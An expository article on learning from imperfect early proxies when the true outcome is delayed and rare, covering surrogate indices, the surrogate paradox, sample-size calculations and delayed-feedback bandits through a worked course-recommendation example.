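# Learning from an imperfect proxy when the true outcome is delayed and rare

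## A quick signal and a slow, rare outcome

In statistics and machine learning, a proxy is an early measurement that stands in for a later result. People need one when they have to act before they know the results of their earlier actions. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) mentions cancer studies, where tumour size is an early substitute for mortality, and job-training programmes, whose effect on lifetime earnings appears only after a long delay.

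Online services constantly face the same problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Typical experiments at such companies last between three days and three months, and everyone at the workshop agreed that this is too short to observe the outcomes the companies care about most. In the paper's standard case, a company changes a ranking algorithm and must use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how many people will be using the service daily in six months. The paper adds that changes to the language model behind a chatbot may pose a similar problem. The problem is harder for a system that learns automatically, because it keeps changing its own behaviour based on whatever signals have already arrived.

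### A site that recommends courses

An imaginary education website shows each new user one course, chosen by either an old rule or a new one. The share of users who open the course within a day is 40% under the old rule and 60% under the new one. But the site wants people to finish courses, and between 1% and 2% of users do so within the six months it allows. Real systems face much the same problem. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) starts with an ebook shop that wants to recommend books customers will finish within 90 days, and that can see after one day how far each customer has read.

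The site picks the old rule or the new one for each arriving user, and that pick is the *action*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "new rule for nine in ten beginners, old rule for everyone else". An *online learner* is a system that updates its choices from feedback while it keeps acting. The *proxy* is whether the user opens the course within a day, and the *true outcome* is whether the user finishes it within six months. *Correlation* measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to +1.

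*Regret* is the true outcome lost by not having taken the best action from the start. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, define it for n decisions as

R_n = max_f Σ r_t(x_t, f(x_t)) − Σ r_t(x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is what the learner knows about user t, a_t is the action the learner took, r_t is the reward (1 if the user finishes, 0 if not), and f ranges over the fixed policies the learner could have followed from the start. If one rule leads 14 users in 1,000 to finish and the other leads 12, a learner that gives the worse rule to half of 100,000 users has a regret of about 100 completions. The sum does not count openings. If the rule that gets more openings is the worse one for finishing, a learner could settle on it within days and keep losing two completions per 1,000 users for as long as it runs.

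One decision looks like this on a calendar:

| Time | Event | What the learner has for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The learner picks a rule and the user sees a course | The user's profile |
| Day 1 | The user has opened the course, or has not | The proxy |
| Days 1–182 | The learner picks rules for everyone else who arrives | The proxy, plus news of a completion if the user is quick |
| Day 182 | The six months run out | The true outcome |

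The long delay in the third row causes the problem. Mann and colleagues point out that the number of decisions the learner makes during the wait matters more than its length in days. With 1,000 new users a day, the site makes about 182,000 more choices before it has the final result of the first. There is also a small asymmetry, because a completion can show up in week three but a failure to finish is certain only at the deadline. An early count therefore favours whichever rule produces fast finishers.

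### Late is different from rare

The site faces three separate problems, each with its own effects: it has to wait to learn whether people finish a course, few of them do, and opening a course is only weakly correlated with finishing it.

How much delay increases regret depends on how outcomes are generated. Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret an amount that depends on how many results are outstanding at once when outcomes are independent draws from fixed probabilities, but multiplies regret when outcomes may follow any sequence. Their method for the second case runs several copies of an ordinary learner and assigns each new decision to a copy with no result pending. A constant delay of τ decisions requires τ + 1 copies, so each copy learns from only a small share of the data. If the ordinary learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the guarantee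 gets worse by a factor of √(τ + 1), which is more than 400 for 182,000 pending users. The guarantee is an upper bound, and possibly a loose one, but Mann and colleagues think a marketplace with a steady stream of new items resembles the second case more than the first.

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), who work on push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, varied delay and scarcity separately in artificial data. When they held back the reward by 7 or 14 days, the learner had no feedback for exactly that long, and its whole learning curve moved later by the same amount. With the 14-day delay, it had not settled after 60 days. To test scarcity, they built two rewards that favoured the same best action, one visible on every event and the other on only 10% of events. A learner given the entire data set at once found the best policy from either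 reward. In step-by-step learning, the curve rose more slowly with the scarce reward, and the learner with the frequent reward ran 50 percentage points ahead before the two converged.

A mathematical treatment comes from Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. In their model an agent makes a series of moves through a space and earns a substantial reward only if it ends up close to a target. They call the reward spatially sparse when the target is small, and temporally sparse when the reward depends on where the whole series of moves ends. The agent learns by trying random variations on its moves and shifting towards those that earned more. Far from the target almost no variation hits, so it has almost nothing to shift towards. The learning time grows roughly as

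e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the starting distance in units of the target's effective width (which includes the agent's own random exploration). By this formula, starting six widths away instead of three makes learning about 180,000 times slower. Adding more moves before the reward did nothing of the kind. It left the time to reach the target unchanged and added a later phase, itself fast, in which the agent straightened its path. Exploring more widely while still far off also helped a great deal, and cut the dependence on distance from exponential to cubic.

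Less of this carries over to the course site than the title might suggest. "Temporal" in the model refers to the number of moves before a reward, and the agent always receives the reward before the next update, with nobody else arriving in the meantime. Rarity also works differently. The agent seldom earns a reward at first because it has not yet found the right actions, and rewards become plentiful once it does, whereas completions stay near 1% under both of the site's rules however much it explores. Vastola and Rajan's equations also average away chance variation, which is most of the site's problem. Their result is good evidence that lateness and rarity slow learning by different mechanisms, but it gives no reason to expect an exponential penalty at the course site, where rarity slows learning simply because there are few completions to count.

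### How many users it takes

Suppose the site sends users to the two rules at random, in equal numbers, and compares the results. The number it needs depends on two error rates: a *significance* level of 5% means that two equally good rules would look different by chance only 5% of the time, and a *power* of 80% means that a real difference of the stated size would show up 80% of the time. For exactly these values Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gave pharmaceutical statisticians a formula simple enough to memorise. For two proportions it is

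n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

with n the number of users in each group, p the average of the two rates and δ the difference between them. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, use the same rule for online experiments today. The 16 is a rounded number. In the full version, which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, set out, it is 2(z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ = 1.96 comes from the significance level and z₂ = 0.84 from the power. That works out at 15.7. Put differently, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the size of its usual chance variation.

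For the proxy, the average of 40% and 60% is 50% and the difference is 20 points:

n ≈ 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2² = 100

For the true outcome, suppose the completion rates are 1.2% and 1.4%, in whichever order. The average is 1.3% and the difference 0.2 points:

n ≈ 16 × 0.013 × 0.987 / 0.002² ≈ 51,000

Testing on the slow outcome takes fifty-one thousand users per group, compared with a hundred for the quick signal. Even groups that large contain only about 616 and 719 finishers, so the result depends on a gap of roughly 100 people. Chance alone would typically move that gap by about 37.

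Najmi (2016), in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, describes services in this position as "data-rich but information-poor". Nearly every user contributes the same observation, "did not finish", and one more of those hardly changes the estimate. Najmi's measure of the problem is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which for a yes-or-no event is √((1 − p)/p) and so climbs as the event gets rarer. Rewriting the rule in terms of the relative difference f = δ/p makes its role plain:

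n ≈ 16 × ((1 − p)/p) / f²

The term (1 − p)/p is about 76 for completion and 1 for the proxy, so the rarity of completion accounts for most of the 500-fold gap. The smaller relative difference, about 15% for completion compared with 40% for the proxy, accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 7.

Even a 15% relative difference is optimistic. In the experience of Kohavi and colleagues, who have together reviewed thousands of online experiments, interface changes usually move a metric by less than 1% and rarely by more than 2% or 3%. Detecting a 2% relative change in a 1.3% completion rate would take about three million users per group. Skipping this sample-size calculation can produce misleading results. An earlier experiment with 919 visits found that rounding the corners of web elements raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison three times, with roughly two to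 three million users each time, and got estimates between 0.16% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

Lehr admits that the rule is crude. Raising the power to 90% changes the 16 to 21 and the 51,000 to about 67,000. The rule also assumes independent observations, which is reasonable if the site counts each user once but wrong if it counts every visit by the same user separately. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment that needed four weeks, instead of the one week given by the standard formula, once they accounted for repeat visits.

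Measuring the true outcome also takes much longer. At 1,000 new users a day, the site needs about 103 days to fill both groups, then must wait six months for the last arrivals' outcomes. Ten times the traffic would fill the groups in about ten days but would not shorten the six-month wait. Lee and colleagues stress this point when they advise companies to plan for a fixed minimum wait. The proxy comparison needs less than a day's arrivals and one more day of waiting.

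### What the saving depends on

Learning from openings alone is worthwhile only if the rule that gets more openings also produces more finishers. The usual evidence for this is the correlation between opening and finishing across users, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a low correlation with a rare outcome doesn't prove that the proxy is bad. Suppose 40% of users open their course on the first day and 1.4% eventually finish. Even if every finisher opened the course on the first day, the correlation would be only about 0.15, because more than 96% of first-day openers never finish.

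A high correlation between a proxy and the true outcome does not prove that the proxy is good, because there are two kinds of correlation. *Unit-level correlation* is how closely the proxy and the true outcome go together across individual people. It is high if users who open a course early are much more likely to finish it. *Action-level correlation* is how closely the effects of different actions on the proxy match their effects on the true outcome. Lee and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the unit-level correlation was +0.77 but the action-level correlation was −1.0. The course site can measure unit-level correlation from old records, but its choice between the two rules depends on action-level correlation.

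Researchers disagree about how a learner may use a signal like this. Athey and colleagues argue that a validated proxy, or a validated prediction built from several early outcomes, can replace the true outcome. Mann and colleagues use the proxy only to help predict the true outcome, which remains the target. On a third view, the learner may optimise the proxy itself, provided its policy stays close to the known behaviour under which people measured the proxy's correlation with the true outcome. The most pessimistic view is that strong optimisation makes an imperfect proxy useless or harmful, because the learner ends up selecting for the proxy's errors.

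## The view that a validated proxy can replace the outcome

Medical statisticians faced the course site's problem long before online services did, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years and require many patients. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out the conditions a substitute measurement, or *surrogate endpoint*, must meet before a trial can rely on it. Economists later developed the idea into a method for predicting the size of a long-term effect from several early signals. These two pieces of work make the strongest case for replacing the true outcome with a proxy.

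### What Prentice required

Some of Prentice's colleagues had defined a surrogate as a measurement "sufficiently well correlated" with the true outcome. Prentice wanted a stricter rule, under which a measurement counts as a surrogate only if testing whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

Prentice worked with death rates over time. For a yes-or-no outcome the two main conditions come to

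P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

where A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. By the first condition, once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. So if two treatments leave the surrogate the same, they leave the outcome the same too, and any real difference has to show up in the surrogate. By the second condition, the surrogate carries some information about the outcome. (Prentice adds a proviso: the treatment's various effects on the surrogate must not happen to cancel out exactly in their effect on average risk.)

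Correlation establishes only the second condition. It describes patients whose surrogates differ for any reason, whereas the first condition concerns the effect of the treatment. When tumour response is the surrogate for death, for example, patients whose tumours disappear may well live longer under every treatment in the trial. But if one treatment is also toxic enough to kill, the first condition fails, and the correlation does not show this.

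No measurement is therefore a surrogate in general. Prentice thought blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when a trial compares drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. The first condition is also hard to meet. For trials of breast cancer screening, Prentice considered replacing deaths with diagnoses of "advanced" cancer. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis ran almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis ran the same risk whether or not they had been screened.

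Prentice's definition concerns only whether a difference exists. Prentice chose it deliberately because it is easier to apply than a rule about the size of the effect, but the people running the course site need to know at least which of their rules is better.

### Filling in the missing outcome

Athey and colleagues estimate the size as well. They assume two sets of data. Past records contain people's early signals and their true outcomes, but not which action each person received. A new experiment contains the action and the early signals, but the outcomes have not arrived yet. The method has three steps:

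1. In the past records, fit a model that predicts the true outcome Y from the early signals S and the person's profile X. The prediction, m(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], is the *surrogate index*.
2. In the new experiment, fill in each person's missing outcome with m(S, X).
3. Compare the average filled-in outcome of the people who got the new action with that of the people who got the old one.

When the experiment is randomised, the estimated effect is simply

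τ̂ = mean of m(S, X) under the new action − mean of m(S, X) under the old action

Suppose the course site's records, all collected under the old rule, show that 2% of users who open their course on the first day finish it, compared with 1% of the rest. The index uses these rates, so it is one percentage point higher for openers. The new rule raises the share of openers from 40% to 60%. Two days after starting the experiment, the site multiplies this increase of 0.2 by the one-point difference and predicts that the completion rate will rise by 0.2 percentage points, from 1.4% to 1.6%.

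The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same profile, those who got the new action do not differ systematically from those who got the old one. It can fail, for example, if a site tries its new rule on its keenest users. Random assignment guarantees it, as long as every kind of user has some chance of getting either action.

*Surrogacy* is Prentice's first condition, applied to the whole set of early signals. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that it rules out both any effect of the action that bypasses the early signals and any hidden cause that the signals and the outcome share. The second is easier to overlook. For example, people with a lot of free time may both open courses and finish them. In past records, opening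 a course then appears to cause completions that were due to free time, and a rule that persuades busy people to open a course will not produce those completions.

*Comparability* means that people with the same signals and profile have the same distribution of outcomes in the past records as in the new experiment. It rules out any change between the two data sets in how signals relate to outcomes, which could happen if the course catalogue changed or a new kind of user joined whom the profile does not capture. Athey and colleagues found no earlier formal statement of this assumption in work on surrogates, although anyone who applies a relationship from past data to a new experiment depends on it.

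The site cannot use these two data sets to check surrogacy or comparability, because neither contains both the action and the outcome for the same person. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications here. Evidence about them can only come from cases where someone waited to observe the outcome.

In return, the site gets precision as well as speed. A filled-in outcome leaves out the variation that the early signals cannot explain, which is nearly all of the variation when the outcome is rare. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend surrogates even in some experiments that run long enough to observe the outcome, particularly if it is rare or noisy.

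### Nine years of job training

Their main evidence comes from GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside county put 4,405 people into the programme and 1,040 into a control group, and researchers followed them for 36 quarters. Over those nine years the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who took the early results at face value would have badly overestimated the nine-year average.

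Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later outcomes. They fitted an index on 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme, and applied it to Riverside's data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt from the first few quarters. The table shows the estimated effect on employment in percentage points. An accurate estimate would be 6.4.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
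|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year estimate, with a standard error of 0.6, half that of the full experiment. For earnings, it estimated an effect of $239 a quarter. The true figure was $249, and the average effect over the first six quarters was $327. This result is impressive because the index corrected for a fading of the effect that had not yet appeared in the Riverside data.

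Athey and colleagues had the real outcomes, so they could also test the assumptions directly. For surrogacy, they checked whether being in the programme still predicted long-term employment after accounting for a person's early record. With one quarter of data, there was still a difference of 5.2 percentage points. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, well within chance. The evidence for comparability was weaker, since employment rates in Riverside were 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, a gap three times its standard error.

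The estimate could be close even though comparability failed, because a gap that is the same for everybody lowers the outcome equally in both groups and cancels when you subtract one from the other. Only a gap that varies with the early signals distorts the comparison. The test measured a single average gap, so it does not show how much the gap varied with those signals.

GAIN is also an easier case than the course site in one respect. Its outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, so employment in the first six quarters was already part of it. On the course site, day-one data include no part of a completion in month five. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar view from industry, where the early version of a metric is usually hard to beat as a predictor of the later one but can do poorly when the target is an infrequent, one-time event such as a travel booking.

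### Choosing whom to treat

An online learner has to choose actions as well as estimate their effects. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which digital subscribers *The Boston Globe* should offer a discount to earn the most over three years.

They argue that choosing requires less than estimating does. If the index overstates a $3 gain as $10, the newspaper still makes the right offer. It loses money only if the index gets the *sign* wrong for some group of subscribers and so recommends the wrong action. Yang and colleagues call the weaker requirement *sign preservation*, and the cost of violating it is

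loss = Σ_x P(x) × [value of the best action for x − value of the action the index picks for x]

with x running over the types of subscriber. The terms are zero wherever the index picks correctly. This is the regret of the previous section, per decision.

In August 2018 they cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 subscribers, out of a sample of about 45,000. Subscribers whom a model thought likely to cancel had a higher chance of getting the discount, but everybody had some chance. The early signals were six months of revenue and of articles read in the site's 20 most visited sections. Yang and colleagues predicted three-year revenue ỹ from these and gave each subscriber a score for each action a:

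score(a) = m̂(x, a) + 1{A = a} × (ỹ − m̂(x, a)) / π(a | x)

Here m̂(x, a) is a model's estimate of the revenue from a subscriber of type x under action a, and π(a | x) is the probability that such a subscriber got a. The second term corrects the estimate using only the subscribers who got a, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to get it. A standard classifier then learned which subscribers had a higher score with the discount than without it.

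The resulting policy gave the discount to 21% of subscribers and, by the index, would raise revenue over three years by $40 per subscriber compared with no discounts (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). In a second experiment in July 2019, with about 95,000 subscribers and six different offers, the learned policy determined who was likely to get an offer, with some randomness added so that it could keep learning. The updated policy was worth a projected $30 per subscriber and hardly ever assigned the larger discounts. Yang and colleagues put the total benefit at $4–5 million, which is also a projection from the index, since nobody had observed three years of revenue.

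They also trained a second policy on the true outcome, using 18 months of revenue from the first experiment. The policy based on the index earned $8 less per subscriber than this one, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies gave the same assignment for 72% of subscribers. Policies trained directly on early revenue, without an index, did not detectably beat offering no discounts. Neither did a policy based on an index that used only the first month, when the discount had not yet run out.

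The comparison with early revenue is good evidence for the index. The comparison with the true outcome is weaker evidence than "statistically indistinguishable" suggests. Yang and colleagues evaluated the policies on a held-out fifth of the subscribers, which would contain only about 160 of the 806 people who got the discount, and the difference depends entirely on the 28% for whom the policies disagree. A loss of $24 over 18 months is not small compared with a projected gain of $40 over three years. They acknowledge this uncertainty. As with GAIN, the early signals included part of the outcome, here the first six of the 18 months' revenue.

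### The surrogate paradox

The main objection to replacing the outcome with an index is that the estimated effect can have the wrong sign even when the data available to the site show no problem. Suppose the new rule at the course site favours courses with catchy titles, which more people open but fewer stick with. It raises opening to 60%, as before, but the completion rate falls by 0.4 points among both openers and non-openers.

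| | Old rule | New rule, predicted by the index | New rule, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who open within a day | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Openers who finish | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Others who finish | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All users who finish | 1.40% | 1.60% | 1.20% |

The site predicts that the new rule will produce two more completions per 1,000 users, but it produces two fewer. This happens even though the new rule produces more openers, and openers finish more often than other users under both rules. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the *surrogate paradox* in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can happen even with proxies that meet several of the formal definitions of a surrogate. They conclude that, in general, you cannot predict the sign of an action's effect on the outcome from the signs of its effect on the proxy and the proxy's effect on the outcome.

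The surrogacy assumption failed. The site randomised, so unconfoundedness holds, and its records describe users of the old rule correctly. But even among users who open the course, finishing depends on the rule. Openers finish 2% of the time under the old rule and 1.6% under the new one. The new rule raises the finishing rate by 0.2 points through its effect on opening and lowers it by 0.4 points in other ways. Even with five million users, the site would get the same wrong answer, with a narrower confidence interval.

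*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a notorious case from medicine. Irregular heartbeats were associated with cardiac death, a drug reduced them, and regulators approved it. Follow-up trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

Hidden common causes can produce the same reversal without any such side effect. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, VanderWeele, who analysed the paradox in 2013, discussed this possibility. Bibaut and colleagues expect a similar problem online. If past data exaggerate how much early engagement matters, a change that raises it can look good overall while lowering long-term retention.

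One version of the paradox does not affect the surrogate index. Suppose 2% of people who watch 10 minutes of a course finish it, 3% of people who watch 100 minutes do, and nobody finishes without watching. If everybody used to watch 10 minutes, and under a new rule 15% watch 100 minutes and the rest watch none, average viewing rises from 10 minutes to 15 while completion falls from 2% to 0.45%. A site that tracked average minutes would wrongly conclude that the new rule was better. The index would give the right answer because it averages predicted completions, not minutes. This version of the paradox is therefore an objection to using a raw proxy, and the paradox counts against the index only when it comes from failed assumptions.

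### More signals and limits on the error

Defenders of the index reply first that opening alone was a poor choice of signal. Athey and colleagues give a similar example. In past data from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy, so an index based on clicks will overrate a clickbait advertisement. Adding time spent on the seller's website should remove much of the error, because people who clicked by mistake leave quickly. Similarly, a school programme may raise later wages through mathematics, language and social skills, but a mathematics test measures only the first.

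The course site could wait a week and record who reaches the third lesson. If 10% of those users finish under either rule and nobody else does, then 14% of users must reach the third lesson under the old rule and 12% under the new one. An index built on this signal correctly predicts completion rates of 1.4% and 1.2%. By the sample-size rule of the previous section, telling 14% from 12% takes about 4,500 users per group, compared with 100 for openings and 51,000 for completions, and the answer arrives within weeks. Real signals will seldom predict completion this accurately, though, and adding more signals to the index does not automatically remove a hidden common cause such as free time. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) and *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) offer methods for that problem.

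Another reply is to work out how wrong the index could be. Athey and colleagues derive the error from a failure of surrogacy, assuming the other two assumptions hold:

true effect − estimated effect = E[ d(S, X) × ρ(S, X)(1 − ρ(S, X)) / (ρ(X)(1 − ρ(X))) ]

d(S, X) is the action's direct effect, the difference it makes among people with the same signals and profile. ρ(S, X) is the chance that a person with those signals and that profile got the new action, and ρ(X) is the chance given the profile alone. The error is small if the direct effect is small or if the signals nearly reveal which action each person got.

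At the course site, half the users get each rule, so ρ(X) is 0.5. Openers have a 60% chance of having had the new rule and other users have a 40% chance, so the fraction is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96 for both groups. The direct effect of −0.4 points causes an error of −0.384 points. The remaining error of −0.016 points comes from a small failure of comparability, because the past records contain no users of the new rule and half the users in the experiment had it.

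If the direct effect is at most c points in either direction, the true effect lies within 0.96c points of the prediction. The predicted gain of 0.2 points is therefore a real gain only if any direct harm is below about 0.21 points. The site could ask people who know the courses, who might be able to judge whether the harm is that small.

Without such an opinion, the limits are wide. For GAIN with six quarters of data, dropping surrogacy and using only the fact that employment is a yes-or-no outcome gives a range from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gives a range from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so we can't tell from either whether the programme helped. Athey and colleagues also calculate that, if the same people's outcomes are available, assuming surrogacy cuts the standard error to a third. This is equivalent to having about nine times as much data, so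 a large part of the method's precision comes from the assumption.

In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) calculate the range of possible effects when action and outcome remain related after the analyst accounts for the signals. *Novel criteria to exclude the surrogate paradox* (2019) gives conditions that analysts can check in observed data. The paradox is ruled out if the conditions hold, but if they fail, some process with the paradox could have produced exactly the same data.

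Athey and colleagues propose building a track record through a public library of indices, each listing the smallest set of early signals that has matched long-term results across several studies of similar programmes. This fits Prentice's warning that a surrogate is good only for particular treatments. It also gives "validated" a definite but limited meaning, since an index that has worked for ten small changes in ranking has not been tested on catchy titles.

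Industry practitioners are similarly divided. Many participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe doubted that the assumptions held on their own platforms and expected confounding. But two organisations reported that effects on their indices closely tracked effects on the long-term outcome, and *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that conclusions drawn from an index at Netflix mostly matched those drawn by waiting for the long-term outcome. The participants thought a biased index could still inform a launch decision, which is close to Yang and colleagues' point about signs.

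### Treatments that do not stop

The GAIN and *Boston Globe* studies measured programmes or discounts that were mostly over when the early signals came in. A change to a ranking algorithm usually stays in place, so it keeps affecting users for months after the site has recorded its early signals. Those signals cannot mediate the effects of later exposure, which makes surrogacy doubtful.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) describes one solution, which Tran, Bibaut and Kallus published in 2024. It treats each user as moving between states, such as active and lapsed, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An analyst can estimate those probabilities from a short experiment with the treatment switched on, then apply them repeatedly to project months ahead. This requires the new assumption that the probabilities stay the same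 throughout.

Hartog and colleagues take a different approach. They treat each past experiment, and not each user, as a single observation. For experiments that ran to the end, they fit

long-term effect = b₀ + b₁ × effect on the first day used + … + b_k × effect on the last day used

and put a new experiment's early effects into the equation. They fit it only on past experiments whose effects followed a similar early course. If treatments in the past also stayed switched on, their continuing influence is already in the coefficients, and the method does not require surrogacy among individual users.

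Hartog and colleagues tried this on 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, using effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55. Under the standard assumptions of surrogacy and comparability, and with a linear relationship, treatment effects should develop over time in the same way as the outcomes themselves. A test rejected this (p = 0.000023), which casts doubt on the assumptions. The new method, trained on earlier experiments and tested on the next 50, predicted long-term effects more accurately than two simplified versions of the surrogate index. The researchers could not test the full index, because it needs data on individual users and they had only group averages.

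This method is an advance for companies with a large archive of long experiments. It replaces comparability with the assumption that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones, so a change unlike any tested before is still a problem. It also suits common outcomes better than rare ones. The theory treats each experiment as large enough that chance variation among users is negligible, which takes many users when the completion rate is 1.3%. The regression also needs at least one past experiment for each early day it uses, which meant 14 at DoorDash. If the course site, with 1,000 new users a day, ran 14 experiments one at a time with 51,000 users per group, filling the groups alone would take about four years.

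## The view that the proxy should only help predict the outcome

One approach keeps the true outcome as the target and uses the proxy only to predict it. The learner acts on that prediction while it waits and revises it as real outcomes come in. This is more cautious than filling in the missing outcomes with a surrogate index, after which a site can make its decision and ignore the real outcomes when they arrive. For example, a site that uses course opens to predict completions will at first recommend a course too often if many people open it but few finish, then recommend it less as completion data arrives. A bad proxy should therefore do only temporary harm, but how long the harm lasts depends on how the learner estimated the proxy's relationship to the outcome.

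### Splitting the prediction in two

Mann and colleagues split their ebook shop's prediction for each book into two parts. One is how far readers get in the first day, and the other is how likely a reader who has got that far is to finish within 90 days:

P(outcome | book) = Σ_z P(outcome | z) × P(z | book)

where z runs over the possible values of the proxy. The shop has to learn P(z | book) separately for each book, but needs only a day to start. It learns P(outcome | z) slowly, because it must wait for outcomes, but it can pool the readers of every book. So when a new book arrives, the shop already knows what a good first day is worth. Mann and colleagues call this a *factored forecaster*.

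Regret here concerns predictions and not recommendations. A forecaster that gave probability p to what actually happened pays −ln p, and its regret is whatever it pays beyond the best fixed predictor. With a delay of D predictions, N books and T predictions in all, the factored forecaster's expected regret is at most of the order of

(D + 1) × |Y||Z| × ln(T/|Z|) + |Z| × N × ln(T/N)

where |Z| is the number of values the proxy can take and |Y| the number of possible outcomes. The delay appears in one term and the number of books in the other, so they add. For a forecaster that ignores the proxy, they can multiply. With a delay of 1,000 predictions and 100 books, D + N is 1,100 and D × N is 100,000. The forecaster without a proxy has to wait again for every new book, whereas the factored one waits only once, to learn what the proxy means.

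As with delay in general, the multiplication occurs only in bad cases, such as when the learner must make thousands of predictions about a popular new book before seeing its first outcome. If books come up at random from a fixed list, regret grows with D + N even without a proxy.

The two-part formula again assumes surrogacy, meaning that a book affects whether a reader finishes it only through the first day's reading. In simulations with a delay of 100, the factored forecaster could still beat the direct one on bursts of new items when a quarter of the proxy values were pure noise, but it usually did much worse when all of them were.

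Mann and colleagues therefore built a second version with a *residual*, which multiplies each P(outcome | z) by a correction, 1 + δ, that can differ from book to book. A separate part of the network learns δ from outcomes as they arrive. Until then, δ stays near zero and the forecaster relies on the proxy. This version comes closest to the view that the proxy should only help predict the outcome, because real outcomes can correct the proxy-based prediction.

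In a test on data from an online marketplace, the proxy was what users had done with an item after two days, and the outcome was what they had done after seven. When five new items appeared each day, the plain factored version and the residual version both beat the direct forecaster. With a more stable set of 100 items, the residual version did about as well as the direct forecaster, but the plain factored version did worse because surrogacy did not quite hold.

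A harder test used GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The forecasters predicted whether a project would receive at least three updates in three weeks, using the first week's updates as the proxy. Partway through, the researchers switched from quiet projects to busy ones, which also changed the link between proxy and outcome. The factored forecasters still recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one, although the plain version's errors stayed somewhat larger than the residual version's.

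Learning is harder in a *bandit* problem, where the learner chooses actions and sees results only for the ones it takes. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) extends the factored idea to bandits. It lets the popularity of books change over time but assumes that the share of downloaders who then read a book stays constant.

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, showed how much depends on that assumption. With K actions, S possible signals, a delay of d decisions and T decisions in all, the best achievable regret in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors and for large T,

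- √((K + min(S, d)) × T) if the link between signal and outcome is fixed
- √((K + d) × T) if the link can change arbitrarily

The second expression is also the regret of a learner with no early signals. So early signals help, in this worst-case sense, only if their meaning is stable and there are fewer possible signals than decisions in the delay. Even with a fixed link, a learner that starts with no knowledge of it can incur additional regret of about d√S while it learns what the signals mean. At the course site d is 182,000, so knowing the link in advance would be very useful.

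### Learning the link from old items

Spotify has years of data from which to learn such a link. It wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep returning to over 60 days, but a new show has no 60-day results yet. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from old shows how early listening relates to later listening, and applies this to new ones.

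The method assumes normal distributions. Each item a has a list of true averages θ_a, one for each signal, and each user u who gets the item produces a list of signals Y_u:

θ_a ~ N(μ, Σ)

Y_u | θ_a ~ N(θ_a, V)

The reward is a fixed weighted sum of the signals, such as the number of days a user listens. The matrix Σ describes how the signals vary together across items (the action-level correlation), and V describes how they vary together across users of the same item. If past courses with high opening rates had low completion rates, Σ would contain a negative correlation, and the learner would predict lower completion for a course with a high opening rate, even if openers finish more often than other users of the same course.

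The probability distribution N(μ, Σ) is the *prior*, which is what the learner believes about a new item before anyone has tried it. Each day then has four steps:

1. For each arriving user, draw a random θ for every item from the current beliefs.
2. Recommend the item whose random draw gives the highest reward.
3. Collect every signal that has newly arrived, such as the second day of listening for one user and the sixtieth for another.
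4. Update the beliefs about each item.

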